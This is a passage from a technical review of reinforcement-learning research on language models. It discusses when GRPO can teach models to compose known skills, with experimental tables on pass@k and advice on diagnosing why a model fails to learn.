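Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, measured by pass@k at the largest feasible k. It is a practical counterpart of the coverage in the theorems. Atomic primitive coverage is the model's success rate on the hardest single step when the prompt gives the right starting point and names the operation. If the model gets three steps right 99%, 95% and 40% of the time, its atomic primitive coverage is 40%.

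These measurements define three regimes:

- **Amplification:** the model can do every step and sometimes produces a whole solution. Training can make its successes more frequent.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can do every step but almost never puts them together.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model cannot do at least one necessary step and almost never produces a whole solution.

If a model solves the whole task but seems unable to do the steps, it has probably memorised the answers or used a different method from the one the experimenter assumed.

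Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 58241 into 82415, and G then turns 82415 into 12415. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and a solution earned a reward only if every step was correct.

Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters received different supervised training and then the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table gives pass@1 on 150 unseen problems before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs:

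| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

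In the fourth row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly when asked to do one at a time. The two Qwen models still learned nothing from GRPO, because they never produced a complete solution. After 100 examples of combined operations, they sometimes succeeded, and GRPO could build on those successes. GRPO also raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within 64 attempts.

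Gemma's correct answers were very rare before training, but common enough for training to reinforce them. It seems to be an exception because it improved after failing all 64 attempts at every test problem. But Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If that means six successes in 128,000 attempts, a model with the same success rate would fail all 9,600 test attempts about 64% of the time.

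The experiment gives clearer evidence that full-solution support matters than that atomic primitive coverage does. Models that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples failed almost every test of G alone, yet used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu therefore does not claim that coverage improves predictions once support is known. But knowing the individual operations did help models learn from combined examples. After 100 of these examples, models that already knew both F and G had some successes, while models that knew only F had none.

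### Preparing a model to learn

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the whole training history. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

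GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training with GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20, by as much as 42 percentage points. The base model occasionally solved the 11-to-14-operation problems, so training had correct solutions to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's edge of competence. Training on problems far beyond it gave little benefit.

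They also tested whether skill at one kind of word problem, such as counting animals in a zoo, transfers to another. Pretraining covered long problems of the first kind but only two-operation problems of the second. GRPO then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model did not learn to solve longer problems of that kind. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. In a pretraining set of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, which is far more data than the few hundred examples Qu used.

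Mid-training can also supply missing skills. It continues ordinary next-token training on data closer to the problems that reinforcement learning will use. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues asked how early reinforcement learning can work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical text, and applied GRPO to versions saved along the way. When applied after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. This was the best of four runs, according to the companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), and some runs did not improve at all. Results were more consistent from about 10 billion tokens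 onwards.

GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained model. When the model had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same problems, GRPO still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes this sharpening. But fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a great deal, and both routes ended at a similar pass@32. GRPO may have added more in the first case because it started from a weaker model.

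On the harder MATH problems, direct GRPO helped but did not match fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap. Quadrupling the model's size raised its accuracy before GRPO but did not increase the gain from GRPO.

Cai and colleagues' method, in which a model learns from a few teacher solutions before each round of GRPO, applies the same idea to released models. Each round used only 20 to 43 teacher solutions. These are the averages of pass@256 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500:

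| Model | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | With teacher solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

Across the five models, the base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems that the base models had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, but chance alone would not explain such a large imbalance.

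Pass@1 also rose on MATH-500 for all five models, though Cai and colleagues give inconsistent figures. For Qwen2.5-7B, one table has 63.9% and another has 46.1%. The base model scored 17.7% and ordinary RLVR scored 24.0%. Ordinary RLVR did better on Qwen3-8B, at 46.2% against 34.4%.

The source of these gains is uncertain. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher solutions without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Also, the DeepSeek model was built to write long reasoning, yet before training it solved only 17% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. A tight limit on response length could explain this surprisingly low score. If so, some of the improvement may come from the model finishing more answers, as Yang found with other models.

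### What should the experimenter change?

Suppose a model usually fails when asked to apply three functions to a word of eight different letters. The right remedy depends on why it fails.

If the model applies each function correctly 95% of the time and solves the whole task in 2% of its attempts, the experimenter should sample more attempts. A group of eight rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing a success, but a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Returning to the problem several times would also work. Training requires no new information because it can reinforce the solutions the model already finds.

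Now suppose the model still applies each function correctly 95% of the time but solves the whole task less than once in a million attempts. If it made no other mistakes when combining the three functions, it would succeed 86% of the time (0.95³), so it must be failing at combining them. Because 64 rollouts would almost certainly all fail, the experimenter should change the sequence of problems, starting with two functions and moving to three once the model succeeds. If it never solves two-function problems either, a few worked examples can provide the first successes, as in Qu's experiment. The experimenter could also supply the result of the first function and let the model finish, much as POPE supplies the start of a solution.

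In the third case, the model knows two of the three functions but has never learned the one that rearranges the letters by a fixed rule. Eight different letters have 40,320 possible orders, so a random guess is almost always wrong. A lucky guess would earn a reward but reveal the answer for only one word. The experimenter should state the rule or fine-tune the model on examples of it, then measure again, because the model may still be unable to combine the three functions.

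Real cases often fall between these. Whether a success rate of one in 10,000 is high enough for ordinary RLVR depends on how many rollouts the experimenter can run.

### Do these results apply to large models?

Yuan and colleagues' string problems leave out much of what makes real problems difficult. They state which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to follow instructions. If it had to find a sequence of three functions that turns one string into another, choosing from 25 functions and allowing repeats, there would be 25³ = 15,625 possible sequences. A mathematician proving a theorem also has to find the steps, but with far more options and no agreed list of basic steps.

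This difference may help explain a conflicting result. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to write programs by combining basic operations. The models learned to combine operations during supervised training. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. The models needed a few examples that they could not solve by a shortcut. Ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not help.

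Evidence from ordinary mathematics is more encouraging. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second required the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 74% of chains of three problems, compared with 46% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Practice on short chains can thus help with longer ones in larger models and more realistic tasks. But models trained on the separate problems already solved about half of the longer chains, so the gain may be mostly in reliability.

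The small experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it had not practised, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. To estimate how much of a large model's improvement comes from learning new combinations, researchers would need to know which skills it had before training, which is hard to establish for natural problems.

### Is a new combination a new ability?

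Yuan and colleagues count a combination of old skills as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. This matches how people usually talk about learning. A child who can add and knows the multiplication tables still has to learn long multiplication, even though it only combines those two skills.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, interpret similar results differently. They taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way at random. They then applied GRPO to longer puzzles. Models taught both methods learned when to use each and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models taught only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, those taught only the backward method levelled off at about 50%, and neither group acquired the other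 method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard longer chains of steps as an improvement in an existing method, and saw no new methods emerge.

The disagreement is partly about words, but some cases are clearer than others. A model that learns the answer to one particular combination has learned very little. Yuan and colleagues' model learned something more general, because it could combine functions it had not practised together and apply more of them in a row. Its gain on five-function problems is better evidence of a new ability than its gain on three-function problems, because the base model already solved 5% of the three-function problems. On the five-function problems, the base model remained about 25 points behind the trained model even with 1,024 attempts.

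These experiments provide little evidence that models invent new methods, which is a stronger achievement than combining known steps. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write simulations that combined familiar features in new ways, and its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. Its success rate stayed near zero on simulations that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same on most mathematics problems that required a new strategy.
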